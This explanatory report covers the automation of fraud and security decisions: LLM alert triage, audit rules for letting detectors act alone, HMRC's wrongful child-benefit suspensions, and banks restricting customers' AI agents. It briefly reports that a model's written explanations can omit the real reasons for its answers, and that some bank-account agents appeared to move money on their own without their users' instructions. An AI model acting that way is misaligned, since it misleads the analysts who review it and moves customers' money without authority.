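A language model can read alerts at any hour, which makes it attractive in computer security, where analysts at large organisations face tens of thousands of alerts a day and very few are real attacks, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026; SOC stands for security operations centre). Tests on security alerts and hijacked accounts show that models are good at dismissing false alarms or at finding real attacks, but rarely at both.

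*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports some of the best results. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, sorted real attacks from false alarms with 98% accuracy on one dataset and 97.1% on another. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the dataset had 30 false alarms and only five real attacks, and the model missed one of the five. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, mistook 16 of the 30 false alarms for attacks.

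*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports worse results from a harder test, which simulated a computer network with harmless surprises such as a holiday, a reorganisation and the launch of a new service. A language model read each alert and decided whether an analyst should see it. It dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing them from 33 a day to about three. But it dismissed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which the evidence it saw included part of a real attack. Of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, 12 to 17 disappeared from the analysts' queue completely.

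When a model dismisses an alert and no person sees it, the system is a closed loop, even if analysts review all the remaining alerts. The organisation should therefore judge the model by the standards it would apply to any software that acts alone. Analysts cannot correct wrong dismissals they never see, and their queue will look better than before because it is shorter and contains fewer false alarms.

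*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly compares automated and human review on 397 difficult cases at Meta, involving advertising accounts that criminals might have hijacked. Experts' judgements served as the right answers. In one version of the system, a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gathered evidence with a set of tools and gave a verdict. In another, it gathered the same evidence, but a separate set of rules, learned from earlier cases, made the decision. Trained reviewers who were not experts judged the same accounts. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported rates, which imply 50 hijacked accounts, although the paper also gives the number as 60.

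| Who decides | Hijacked accounts found, out of 50 | Other accounts wrongly judged hijacked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human reviewers | 26 | 25 |
| Language model | 46 | 138 |
| Rules, using the model's evidence | 33 | 41 |

The human reviewers missed almost half of the hijacked accounts, so they are a weak safeguard here. The model found nearly all of them, but three of every four accounts it flagged were not hijacked. If a missed hijacking does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, the human reviewers' errors do the least total harm in this sample. Between 2.3 and 7.5 times, the rules' errors do the least, and above that the model's do. The sample is too small to show that the rules are better than people. Palma and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two on a measure that combines both kinds of error, but they did find that the rules were significantly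 better than the model's own verdict.

When the model investigates and the rules decide, a manager can also read the rules to see why Meta would restrict an account, and can change them. A language model's written explanation is a less reliable guide to the reasons for a decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's stated reasoning can omit the features that led to its answer. An analyst who reads a persuasive explanation may approve a decision that the model reached for another reason.

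A second opinion from a model can also show which cases need a person. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a fraud detector and a language-model agent judged the same transactions. If the system had referred a case to a person whenever the two disagreed and the detector's score was high enough, it would have caught two of the agent's errors without referring any case the agent had judged correctly. Two errors are very few, and the researchers did not test this rule with fraud analysts. The rule also misses errors that the detector and the agent share, which are likely if both rely on the same data.

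A more cautious use is to let the model rank the alerts without closing any. Analysts would start with the cases it ranks as most serious, and a real attack that it ranked too low would still be in the queue. Where analysts have until the end of the day, this avoids most of the damage from the model's mistakes. On Pix, it does so only if there are enough analysts to finish the queue within half an hour. Otherwise, the transfers at the bottom settle without review, as they would if the model had closed their alerts.

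## When there is enough evidence to let a system act alone

A bank that wants its software to refuse transfers without asking anyone can make the following argument:

1. Fraud happens faster than people can respond.
2. The bank cannot recover the money afterwards.
3. The bank can cheaply undo a refusal that turns out to be wrong.
4. The detector is reliable enough.

For instant payments, the evidence in earlier sections supports the first two claims. Transfers settle in seconds, and on Pix little of the stolen money is recovered.

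The third claim depends on the action. Microsoft's Defender security software can automatically isolate a company's computers when it detects ransomware. A mistake could be as disruptive as an attack, so Microsoft introduced the feature cautiously and excluded key systems, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*.

The fourth claim is the hardest to check. Microsoft reports, based on production data, that the detectors behind these actions have a precision of 99% or higher, so at most about one in a hundred actions would be a mistake. A security team can test this figure by examining the isolated computers, which should still contain traces of the attack, but a bank that refuses a payment has nothing to examine because the suspected fraud never took place.

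### Why the evidence runs out after launch

Before launch, a bank can test a detector on old payments whose outcomes it knows. Once the detector starts refusing payments, the bank only suspects that those payments were fraudulent and has no confirmed outcome for them, as Tax, de Vries and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, it will train the next detector to treat the last one's false alarms as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the same problem for blocked account openings.

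Leaving blocked payments out of the training data causes a different problem. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat gives the example of a company that retrains its model after a year, using the same method and amount of data, and gets a much worse model. The main cause is that the first model has been blocking fraud all year, so the training data no longer represents the payments people attempt. Fraudsters may also have changed their tactics, but Manapat says this does not explain such a large drop in performance.

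Fraud labels for payments that go through arrive late. At the payments company Ant International, about 66% of fraud labels for payments made in April and May 2026 arrived within 30 days, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 98% within 120 (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *TRIDENT-Seq*). These shares count only the labels that Ant had received by late October, so the true delays are slightly longer. A bank that evaluated last month's payments today would therefore miss at least a third of the fraud its detector had let through. Stripe waited 60 days before evaluating a model, but on Ant's figures it would still have missed about one fraud in seven. Reports can also come late on Pix, where users have 80 days to contest a payment.

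Tax and colleagues describe drift in fraud detection as nearly constant, because fraudsters modify a blocked attack until it works. Honest customers also change their habits, for example during a pandemic. Improvements elsewhere in the company can cause drift too. For example, a better detector at login changes which fraudsters reach the payment page.

While waiting to learn which transactions were fraudulent, many organisations monitor the detector's inputs, such as payment amounts and device types. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this approach on about 590,000 online transactions by introducing artificial changes and withholding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change that affected the inputs, but missed the changes in which the inputs looked the same and different transactions were fraudulent. A fraudster can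 cause this kind of change on purpose by keeping to ordinary amounts and familiar-looking devices.

Delay alone only makes the bank's estimates out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the estimates also become biased when the detector's decisions affect which labels arrive, as happens when it refuses payments. Waiting longer doesn't remove this bias.

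### Why past data cannot certify today's risk

Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no amount of past data can guarantee a detector's current error rate unless the organisation assumes something about how fast fraud can change.

Suppose a bank is about to approve 10,000 payments automatically. It has today's scores and all the labels that have arrived so far, but it doesn't yet know which of the payments are fraudulent. The bank could have exactly the same information whether all 10,000 were legitimate or all were fraudulent, so it would make the same decision in either case. If it approved them, its error rate would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. No calculation based on that information can therefore guarantee an error rate below 2%, or below any other limit short of 100%.

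Any bank would dismiss the second world as absurd, but to do so it has to make an assumption about change, that fraud cannot rise from its past level to 100% overnight. The possibility that fraud could double in a month is much harder to dismiss. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) contains a similar result for machine learning in general. The same new inputs can be consistent with different error rates, so a method that estimates accuracy without new labels works only if its assumption about the change is correct.

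### Permission to approve, permission to block

Deng's procedure turns this assumption into a number that the organisation must choose in advance. Software approves payments that score below a lower threshold and blocks those that score above a higher one, and analysts review the rest. One error limit applies to the share of approved payments that are fraudulent, and another to the share of blocked payments that are legitimate.

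The organisation then audits payments at random, each with the same known probability. It uses only the labels that have already arrived, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate for each candidate threshold. The bound is higher than the observed rate because a small sample may have been lucky. To this it adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. Software may act alone only if

upper bound + (largest assumed daily rise in the error rate × average age of the evidence in days) ≤ limit.

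Among the thresholds that pass, the procedure selects the ones that automate the most payments. If no threshold passes for an action, analysts continue to handle that action. A detector can therefore be allowed to approve payments but not to block them. If the ranges for approving and blocking overlap, the procedure switches off automatic blocking for that period.

Deng gives an example from a dataset of online purchases. Audits of 6,643 payments found 85 frauds, an error rate of 1.28%. The upper bound on that rate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so with no allowance for age, software could approve payments with scores up to 0.0373. That day it approved 2,777 payments and sent 490 to analysts. The analysts also audited 308 of the approved payments, so they reviewed 798 of the day's 3,267 payments, or 24.4%. The labels later showed that 1.48% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

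The threshold in this example passed by a small margin. The evidence was 15.2 days old on average, so the threshold would have failed if the organisation had assumed that the error rate could rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. At that pace, an error rate of 1.28% would take almost seven months to double.

### How many audits are enough

The simplest case is one in which the audits find no errors and the evidence is fresh. If the true error rate is r, the probability that n random audits all turn out clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than a limit r, this probability must be 5% or less, which gives

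n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − r).

| Limit on the error rate | Audits needed if none finds an error |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The number of clean audits needed is roughly three divided by the limit. For a 2% limit, it is 149, and a single error raises the requirement to 236 audits. If the allowance for age uses up half of that limit, the organisation needs 299 clean audits.

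Testing several thresholds increases the number of clean audits required. An organisation that tries 40 thresholds, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, will probably find at least one that does. Deng therefore divides the 5% across all the thresholds, the two actions and every period in which the organisation repeats the test. With 40 candidate thresholds for each action, the number of clean audits required for a 2% limit rises from 149 to 390 in the first period and 846 by the hundredth.

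The last row of the table shows the case where fraud is very rare. On Pix, only about 0.0056% of transfers lead to an accepted fraud claim, so a bank could approve everything and still be far below a limit of 0.1%. A limit of 0.001% would be meaningful, but the audits would take about 30,000 hours at six minutes per case, which Zeimarani and colleagues take as typical. For approved payments, the bank can instead wait for complaints, which are free to collect but leave out victims who never report the fraud. The shortage of evidence is worse for blocked payments, because complaints can't confirm that a block was correct.

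### Results on three datasets

Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets, using the earlier part of each to train and tune the detector and the later part to test it. The datasets contain labels but no record of real audits, so Deng simulated the audits and the label delays. The simulated audits always reveal the right answer, whereas a real analyst auditing a payment that the software would have blocked can only give an opinion. The table shows the results without allowance for drift.

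| Dataset | Limit on fraud among approved payments | Automated | Still reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IEEE-CIS, online purchases | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline, European card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++, blockchain transactions | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The two percentages in each row add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the payments handled automatically, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. More auditing provides more evidence but also more work, so an intermediate rate works best. On the online purchases, analysts reviewed 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%.

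In the card dataset, which covers only two days, the automated share ranged from about 33% to 96% depending on which payments happened to be audited. Late labels reduced automation. On the blockchain data, with an audit rate of 20%, the automated share fell from 75.3% when labels arrived immediately to 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late.

Deng's procedure kept average error rates below the limits, but so did a simpler policy that set its thresholds only once. On the card payments, the simpler policy needed analysts for only 29.1% of cases. Deng's procedure adds a guarantee, but it holds only if the assumption about drift is correct. On the blockchain data, where Deng's main results assume no drift, error rates for individual periods exceeded their limits about a fifth of the time.

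Only the blockchain data supported any automatic blocking. At most 5% of blocked payments could be legitimate, and the card dataset was probably too small to show that a detector met this limit. It contained 346 frauds after the training period, so auditing a fifth of them gives about 69 cases. Even a perfect detector would need at least 154 at 95% confidence, after correcting for testing 40 thresholds. The online purchase data included thousands of frauds, so the likely problem there was that too many legitimate payments also had high scores. The 5% limit is strict, since a bank that follows the threshold formula would accept many more false stops on large transfers.

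### When the allowance for drift grows

The next table shows the share of payments that software could handle as drift increases. Drift is the largest rise in the error rate assumed for one period, as a percentage of the limit. For the online purchases, where a period is one day, a drift of 2.5% means the error rate is assumed to rise by at most 0.05 percentage points a day.

| Dataset | No drift | 0.5% drift | 1% drift | 2.5% drift | 5% drift | 10% drift |
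|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online purchases | 84.4% | 71.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 56.5% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Blockchain | 81.3% | 77.9% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Synthetic account applications | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a period is an hour for card payments and a month for account applications. But in all three real datasets, automation drops sharply under assumptions that a cautious manager might reasonably make. At a drift of 2.5%, allowing for the age of the evidence takes up 37% of the error limit for online purchases, leaving almost no room for uncertainty about the sample.

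The last row shows a failed stress test. Before running it, Deng required automation to fall to zero at a drift of 10%, but it stayed above 99% in all ten runs. The evidence was only about one period old, so the allowance used only a tenth of the limit. The limit was also easy to meet, because 1.3% of the applications were fraudulent and the limit was 2%, so software could have approved every application and stayed within it. Deng concludes that organisations cannot all use the same drift figure to decide when to return to manual review.

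Choosing the figure is the weakest part of the method. Deng tried to derive it from the earlier part of each dataset, but there were so few audits that the possible rise between periods was typically 8 to 16 times the whole error limit. In the worst cases of a separate simulation, an organisation that assumed half the true drift permitted unsafe automation 61% of the time, compared with 4% when the assumption was correct. Assuming one and a half times the true drift almost eliminated unsafe permissions, but the organisation then permitted safe automation only about 1% of the time, down from 30%.

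### Running silently and releasing gradually

A safer way to gather evidence is to run the new detector alongside the existing process, where it scores live events and logs what it would have done but can't act. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls this a shadow deployment, which engineers use because tests on old data cannot fully predict how a model will behave in use. According to Solozobov, it is standard practice at large payment processors.

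*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that in September 2022 researchers used a model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless, while a public service continued to choose whom to help in its usual way. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The service had given rental assistance to 12 people on the list, and some of them might otherwise have become homeless too, so the model may have been right about more than 22 people. A bank testing a new detector has the same problem if its old detector keeps blocking payments during the trial, because the bank never learns whether the new detector was right about the blocked payments.

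Ant International split its trial on small merchants' payments into two stages. From 8 June to 2 August 2026, three models scored payments but did not stop any, because, as Han and colleagues explain, blocked transactions cannot produce chargebacks. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored as most suspicious contained 29.8% of the risky transactions, compared with 7.4% for the old model. In the second stage, which lasted until 14 October, each model made real decisions on a randomly assigned share of payments. The new model's chargeback rate was 28% lower than the old one's, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 42%.

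During the first stage, fraud that the models could have stopped went through for eight weeks. The second stage ended only 11 days before the researchers counted the losses, so many labels had not arrived. The delay affected all three models, so it matters less for comparing them than for estimating total losses. Ant monitored false declines and could return to the earlier system, but the published results for the second stage cover only fraud losses.

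Gradual release starts with a small share of traffic, which limits the damage from a bad model but also how much the organisation can learn. A bank with a million payments a day and 150 frauds per million would have about 45 frauds a month in a 1% share, and more than a third of them would still be unreported at the end of the month. Drift also makes it harder to compare the new model with the old one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a company often releases a new model because the data has changed, and the data may keep changing during the trial. The change may also have distorted the new model's training data.

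If the trial goes badly, restoring the old model may not be enough. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends recording every version of the data processing that each model depends on, so that engineers can restore both together. A system that succeeds in a trial on a small share may still fail at full scale, as the British benefit rollout in the next section shows.

### Letting suspected fraud through

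Letting a random sample of flagged payments through is the most direct way to find out how many stops are wrong. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold, and the company releases 5% of them. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 prove fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, which implies about 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below it and go through. Recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

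The same weighting works for missed cases. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-quality checker that audits a sample of the items it passed automatically, selecting each with a known probability, and uses the results to estimate how many bad items it missed.

Releasing every flagged payment with the same probability wastes money on obvious fraud. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores. Releasing payments near the threshold costs less because, at a threshold set by the formula, stopping and releasing a payment have the same expected cost. But very low probabilities make the estimates unstable. If the company releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one released counts as 10,000 in the estimates. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day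 measurement period.

A random release can also help a persistent fraudster. Someone who tries a payment 20 times, with a 5% chance of release each time, has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Manapat suggests making one random decision for the whole payment session. This also keeps the statistics valid, because repeated attempts by the same person are not independent evidence.

The cost of releasing some stopped transfers at random to measure how often the detector is wrong can be modest when most stops are wrong. In the earlier Pix example, the detector stops 45 frauds and 1,000 legitimate transfers per million. Releasing 5% of these at random lets through about two frauds, worth R$4,400 in total, and spares 50 honest customers refusals that would have done about R$2,900 of harm in total. The net cost is roughly R$1,500 per million transfers.

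The objection to letting suspected fraud through as an experiment is that the bank gains the knowledge while somebody else may lose the money. With card fraud, Manapat explains, the merchant usually bears the loss after the cardholder disputes the payment. He gives a hypothetical example of a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately allows. A payment company that runs such an experiment should cover the chargebacks from its own budget instead of leaving them to merchants. With a transfer to a scammer, the loss may fall on a customer who never agreed to take part and whose savings the bank could have protected. Compensating the customer doesn't undo the distress, and the scammer still profits. Some rules also forbid these experiments. In Brazil, a bank with a well-founded suspicion of fraud must reject the transfer.

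A bank that never tests its refusals may refuse honest customers for years without knowing how many. Tax and colleagues mention releasing payments selectively, favouring those where the expected cost is low or the model is uncertain. A bank could also hold a random sample of flagged transfers and have an analyst call each customer before the bank refuses the transfer. This would give some evidence about false stops without releasing money to a suspected scammer, although a customer coached by a scammer may give the wrong answer.

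Every exclusion limits what the bank learns. If it releases only flagged transfers of up to €200, it can measure how often it wrongly refuses small payments, but it won't know how often it refuses larger genuine ones, such as a €1,900 deposit on a flat.

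## False stops and the people they fall on

A bank's statistics record one false stop whether a customer loses a flat because software refused her €1,900 deposit or has to pay for a coffee with a different card. The threshold formula can allow for the difference only if somebody estimates how much each stop harms the person affected.

A false stop can cost a person money, such as the payment itself or the overdraft fee that follows when it doesn't arrive. It also takes up time on the phone and filling in forms. The burden of proof shifts to the person too. An organisation can stop a payment because of one line in a database, and the person then has to find documents to show that the line is wrong, which is especially hard if they have to prove that something never happened. Some people are far more likely than others to be stopped by mistake because of where they live, how they travel or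 what work they do.

An average error rate can hide which customers are wrongly stopped and how seriously it affects them. Suppose a bank wrongly stops 1,000 of its one million customers in a year, or 0.1%. If 500 of them belong to a group of 20,000 who regularly cross a border, the rate is 2.5% in that group and about 0.05% among everyone else. The average would also be the same whether the stops delayed grocery money or payments for streaming subscriptions.

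### Child benefit and the passenger records

In 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for thousands of families who were entitled to it. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, describes how this happened.

HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child in 2026-27. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. But a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. To find such families, HMRC arranged for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, to match claims against its records of air passengers.

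The records had known gaps. They come mainly from details airlines send before departure, so they can include people who never boarded. The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and the data on people entering were not available on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office told HMRC that it could use the records to decide whom to ask, but not to establish where somebody lived.

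HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 child benefit claimants. Data matching identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Staff removed 79 for reasons such as government service overseas, and another 527 because payroll records showed they were still working in the UK. Staff suspended payments to the remaining 3,656, of whom 61% proved ineligible, compared with 50% in HMRC's other child benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the full programme would save £14 for every £1 it cost.

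### Three changes before the rollout

The first rollout began in August 2025 with three changes. HMRC moved the initial check of payroll records, known as the PAYE check after the Pay As You Earn tax system, to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. It had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC considered the check too difficult for them because it takes some judgement. For example, a pension from a former employer can appear in the records of somebody who has left the country.

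The second change was an accident. In the pilot, the Home Office looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it looked back five years. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claims that produced a match was about the same as in the pilot and nothing seemed wrong. One would expect a longer period to produce more matches, and it is unclear why it didn't. The longer period made claimants more likely to lose payments over an absence that had ended before the child was born.

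The third change was a longer letter for everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. Its form had 73 questions over 14 pages, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC wanted more detail because some people who move to Europe can keep the benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. It sent the long form to travellers of every nationality and asked for passports, birth certificates, payslips and letters from employers, schools and doctors. HMRC had not tested the form. It believes most claimants in the rollout received it but cannot say how many.

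At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to drop the check and lengthen the letter. No single senior official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of either decision.

### What was automatic

HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end anyone's eligibility. Analysts matched the databases, and staff then suspended each payment by hand, following written guidance, so the rollout was not a closed loop.

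For the claimant it worked much like one. Staff suspended the payment as soon as they opened the enquiry, before she had a chance to answer and without the main check that could have given them new information. HMRC says that staff could take other circumstances into account, such as a request for more time. But a claimant could ask for more time only after receiving the letter that also notified her of the suspension.

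The National Audit Office calls only one step automatic, which is HMRC's reinstatement of 5,327 payments by mid-November. Staff first looked for evidence of employment, so "automatic" seems to mean that claimants did not have to send any documents. By the end of October, HMRC had trained the new staff to use a simplified payroll check. If it had done this in August, those claimants would have kept their payments.

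### How many stops were false

The table shows the outcomes as of April 2026. The last row is calculated from the others and excludes the 527 people whom staff removed in the pilot, because HMRC never suspended their payments.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
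| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Likely false stops | 1,411 | 14,156 |

The 14,156 likely false stops make up 59% of the suspended claims but affected only 0.2% of all families who receive child benefit. Before the rollout, HMRC had estimated that its enquiries would reach less than 1% of recipients in error, and that these people would face a "small additional administrational burden". HMRC was right about the number of people but underestimated the burden, at least for many of those who faced 73 questions with their payments already stopped.

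The missing payroll check accounts for 5,327 of the likely false stops, or 38%. HMRC would probably have suspended the other 8,829 even with the check, because it had decided to suspend first and ask afterwards. It had also suspended first in the pilot, where 39% of the suspended claims belonged to eligible people. HMRC took the pilot as confirmation that immediate suspension was right, because the other 61% were ineligible.

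These counts could be too high or too low. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some ineligible people may have kept the benefit. HMRC thinks this explains why the rollout found a lower share of ineligible claims than the pilot. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* reports that Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, ignored the letter because she thought it was a scam. HMRC's records showed her moving to Spain, but she has never been there and has no passport. She called when her payment did not arrive, and HMRC restored it a week later.

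Early figures were even less reliable. By 30 November 2025, as The Detail reported, HMRC had confirmed 14,994 claimants as eligible and only 1,019, or 4.3%, as ineligible, with 7,781 cases still open. An MP cited the 4.3% as if it were the final result. But eligible people had a good reason to respond quickly. HMRC finished 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December and only 10% of the ineligible ones, so the share of ineligible claims later rose to 38%. (The number of eligible claimants also fell slightly, presumably because HMRC reclassified some cases.)

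### Why the errors clustered

Suppose a family flies from Belfast to Spain, then flies back to Dublin and drives home across the open land border. The Home Office's data includes a record of their departure but not their return, so the family appears to have emigrated.

Everyone who takes this route is exposed to the same error. Random mistakes would be spread across all claimants, but this one affects the same kind of family each time and can affect them again after their next holiday. HMRC needed a separate source of evidence, such as payroll records, because the return journey isn't in the travel records and checking them again wouldn't reveal it.

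About 800 claimants in the first rollout lived in Northern Ireland. Even if all of them were eligible, they would make up less than 6% of the likely false stops. The same gap led to false stops for people elsewhere who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, because the matching used only flights. Others had never left. One woman had planned to attend a wedding in Norway, but it was cancelled. Another missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. A third family didn't fly because their child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

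The payroll check protects people unequally too. It can clear parents who are employees, but not those who are self-employed or have no job. The people still under suspicion after the check will therefore include a higher share of parents without a regular wage, and a missed payment does the most harm to some of them. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error differs between groups of claimants. HMRC should also analyse how the risk of a false stop differs between these groups.

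### £60 million saved, £3,200 paid

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. But it also handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants and, by April 2026, had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. HMRC regards the low compensation and the low number of complaints as signs that claimants' experience was not too bad.

Compensation is a poor measure of the harm, because claimants who had just proved where they lived then had to show HMRC financial loss or distress to qualify. About one in 280 of those whose payments were wrongly stopped received compensation.

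The larger omission is the money that families went without. An exact total is impossible because HMRC has no figures on how long it took to restore payments. A month's benefit for one child is about £117 at the 2026-27 rate, so withholding that from each of the 14,156 families would come to about £1.7 million. HMRC later paid the arrears, but that would not refund an overdraft fee or make up for the worry.

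The £60 million covers a much longer period. HMRC based the estimate on roughly 9,500 ineligible claims, so it works out to about £6,300 per claim, or more than four years of payments for one child. It is also a gross figure, and HMRC has not yet worked out how much it spent fixing the problems.

Even with generous allowances for all this, the programme probably saved far more than it cost. But HMRC could have made most of those savings without suspending payments immediately, so they don't justify the immediate suspensions. If HMRC had given everyone a month to reply, it would have paid the 9,010 ineligible claimants for an extra month, which would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child. Suspending at once protected less than 2% of the £60 million, and it withheld more from eligible families than from ineligible ones.

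This calculation excludes the damage to public trust, which HMRC acknowledges. If more people ignore official letters or hesitate to claim, later checks will be harder to run.

### The redesign

HMRC began a second rollout in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to respond before it suspends their payments. If they don't, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month before it decides.

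Staff once again check payroll records before contacting anyone. They also remove claimants whose child was born after the absence and those whom HMRC already knows to be eligible under international agreements. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC has excluded people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. At first it also excluded those who travelled elsewhere, but it brought them back in April because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's.

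The new form has 15 questions and asks for bank statements and travel documents as evidence. Only people who might qualify under the withdrawal agreement receive the long questionnaire, as a follow-up. Since April, claimants have been able to send their evidence online.

HMRC also capped new cases at 50 a week and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. In the first rollout, it had opened 268 enquiries in the week of 8 September 2025 and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Claimants had a month to respond, so HMRC was suspending thousands of payments before it could learn from the replies to the previous batch. It recognised the problem in mid-October, when more people were calling, but still opened another 9,839 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, about two-fifths of the total.

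The cap of 100 enquiries a week cannot last if HMRC is to reach its savings target. HMRC originally planned to identify about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years, and the cap allows only 26,000 enquiries in that time. It intends to raise the number gradually and bring in experienced staff. In the first weeks of the second rollout, a separate team checked every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letter. Checks like these become expensive at thousands of cases a week, the volume at which errors would again build up fastest.

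### Stopping a customer's own software

The law defines who is entitled to child benefit, so HMRC could eventually establish which suspensions were wrong. A false stop is harder to define when a customer has asked software to act for her.

In October 2026 several large American banks restricted the use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) in customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, names Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi. Customers had typically given the agents their usernames and passwords. The banks generally let outside agents see an account but not move money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

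Suppose a customer tells her agent to pay the rent and the bank blocks the payment. She authorised it, so for her this is a false stop. But most banks require customers to log in themselves, so the bank can reply that the agent's login broke its rules and the activity was never legitimate.

The banks' main reason is that they often cannot tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions or had permission to enter the account at all, as bank executives told Mills. Some agents also appeared to act on their own. In that case the customer authorised the agent but not the transfer, and would probably want the bank to stop it. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' related concern that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

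Liability is another reason. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America will keep its limits on AI agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments they authorise. The bank also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

The current size of the danger is unclear. Morgan Stanley says it has seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, which also blocks agents, receives a daily count of the blocks and says there are not many, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

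Critics can point out that banks also profit from keeping agents out, because an agent could move idle money to an account that pays more interest. Albu cites an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, almost half of their combined earnings. McKinsey had warned a year earlier that customers' use of AI could cut bank profits by up to $170 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several of the banks are also building their own AI assistants. The security risk is still real, but the banks have a reason to keep the restrictions longer than security requires.

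Another objection is that banks are passing losses to customers. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that under American payment rules, customers who share a password can be left to bear the loss. On 24 November, Wells Fargo introduced terms under which it treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have also warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). California is examining whether such terms are unfair (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026), and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal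 Fights Loom* expect litigation.

The two policies are in tension because, if an agent's instruction counts as the customer's own, a bank that blocks it has stopped an authorised payment. The bank could answer that its terms determine only who bears a loss and do not oblige it to accept every instruction.

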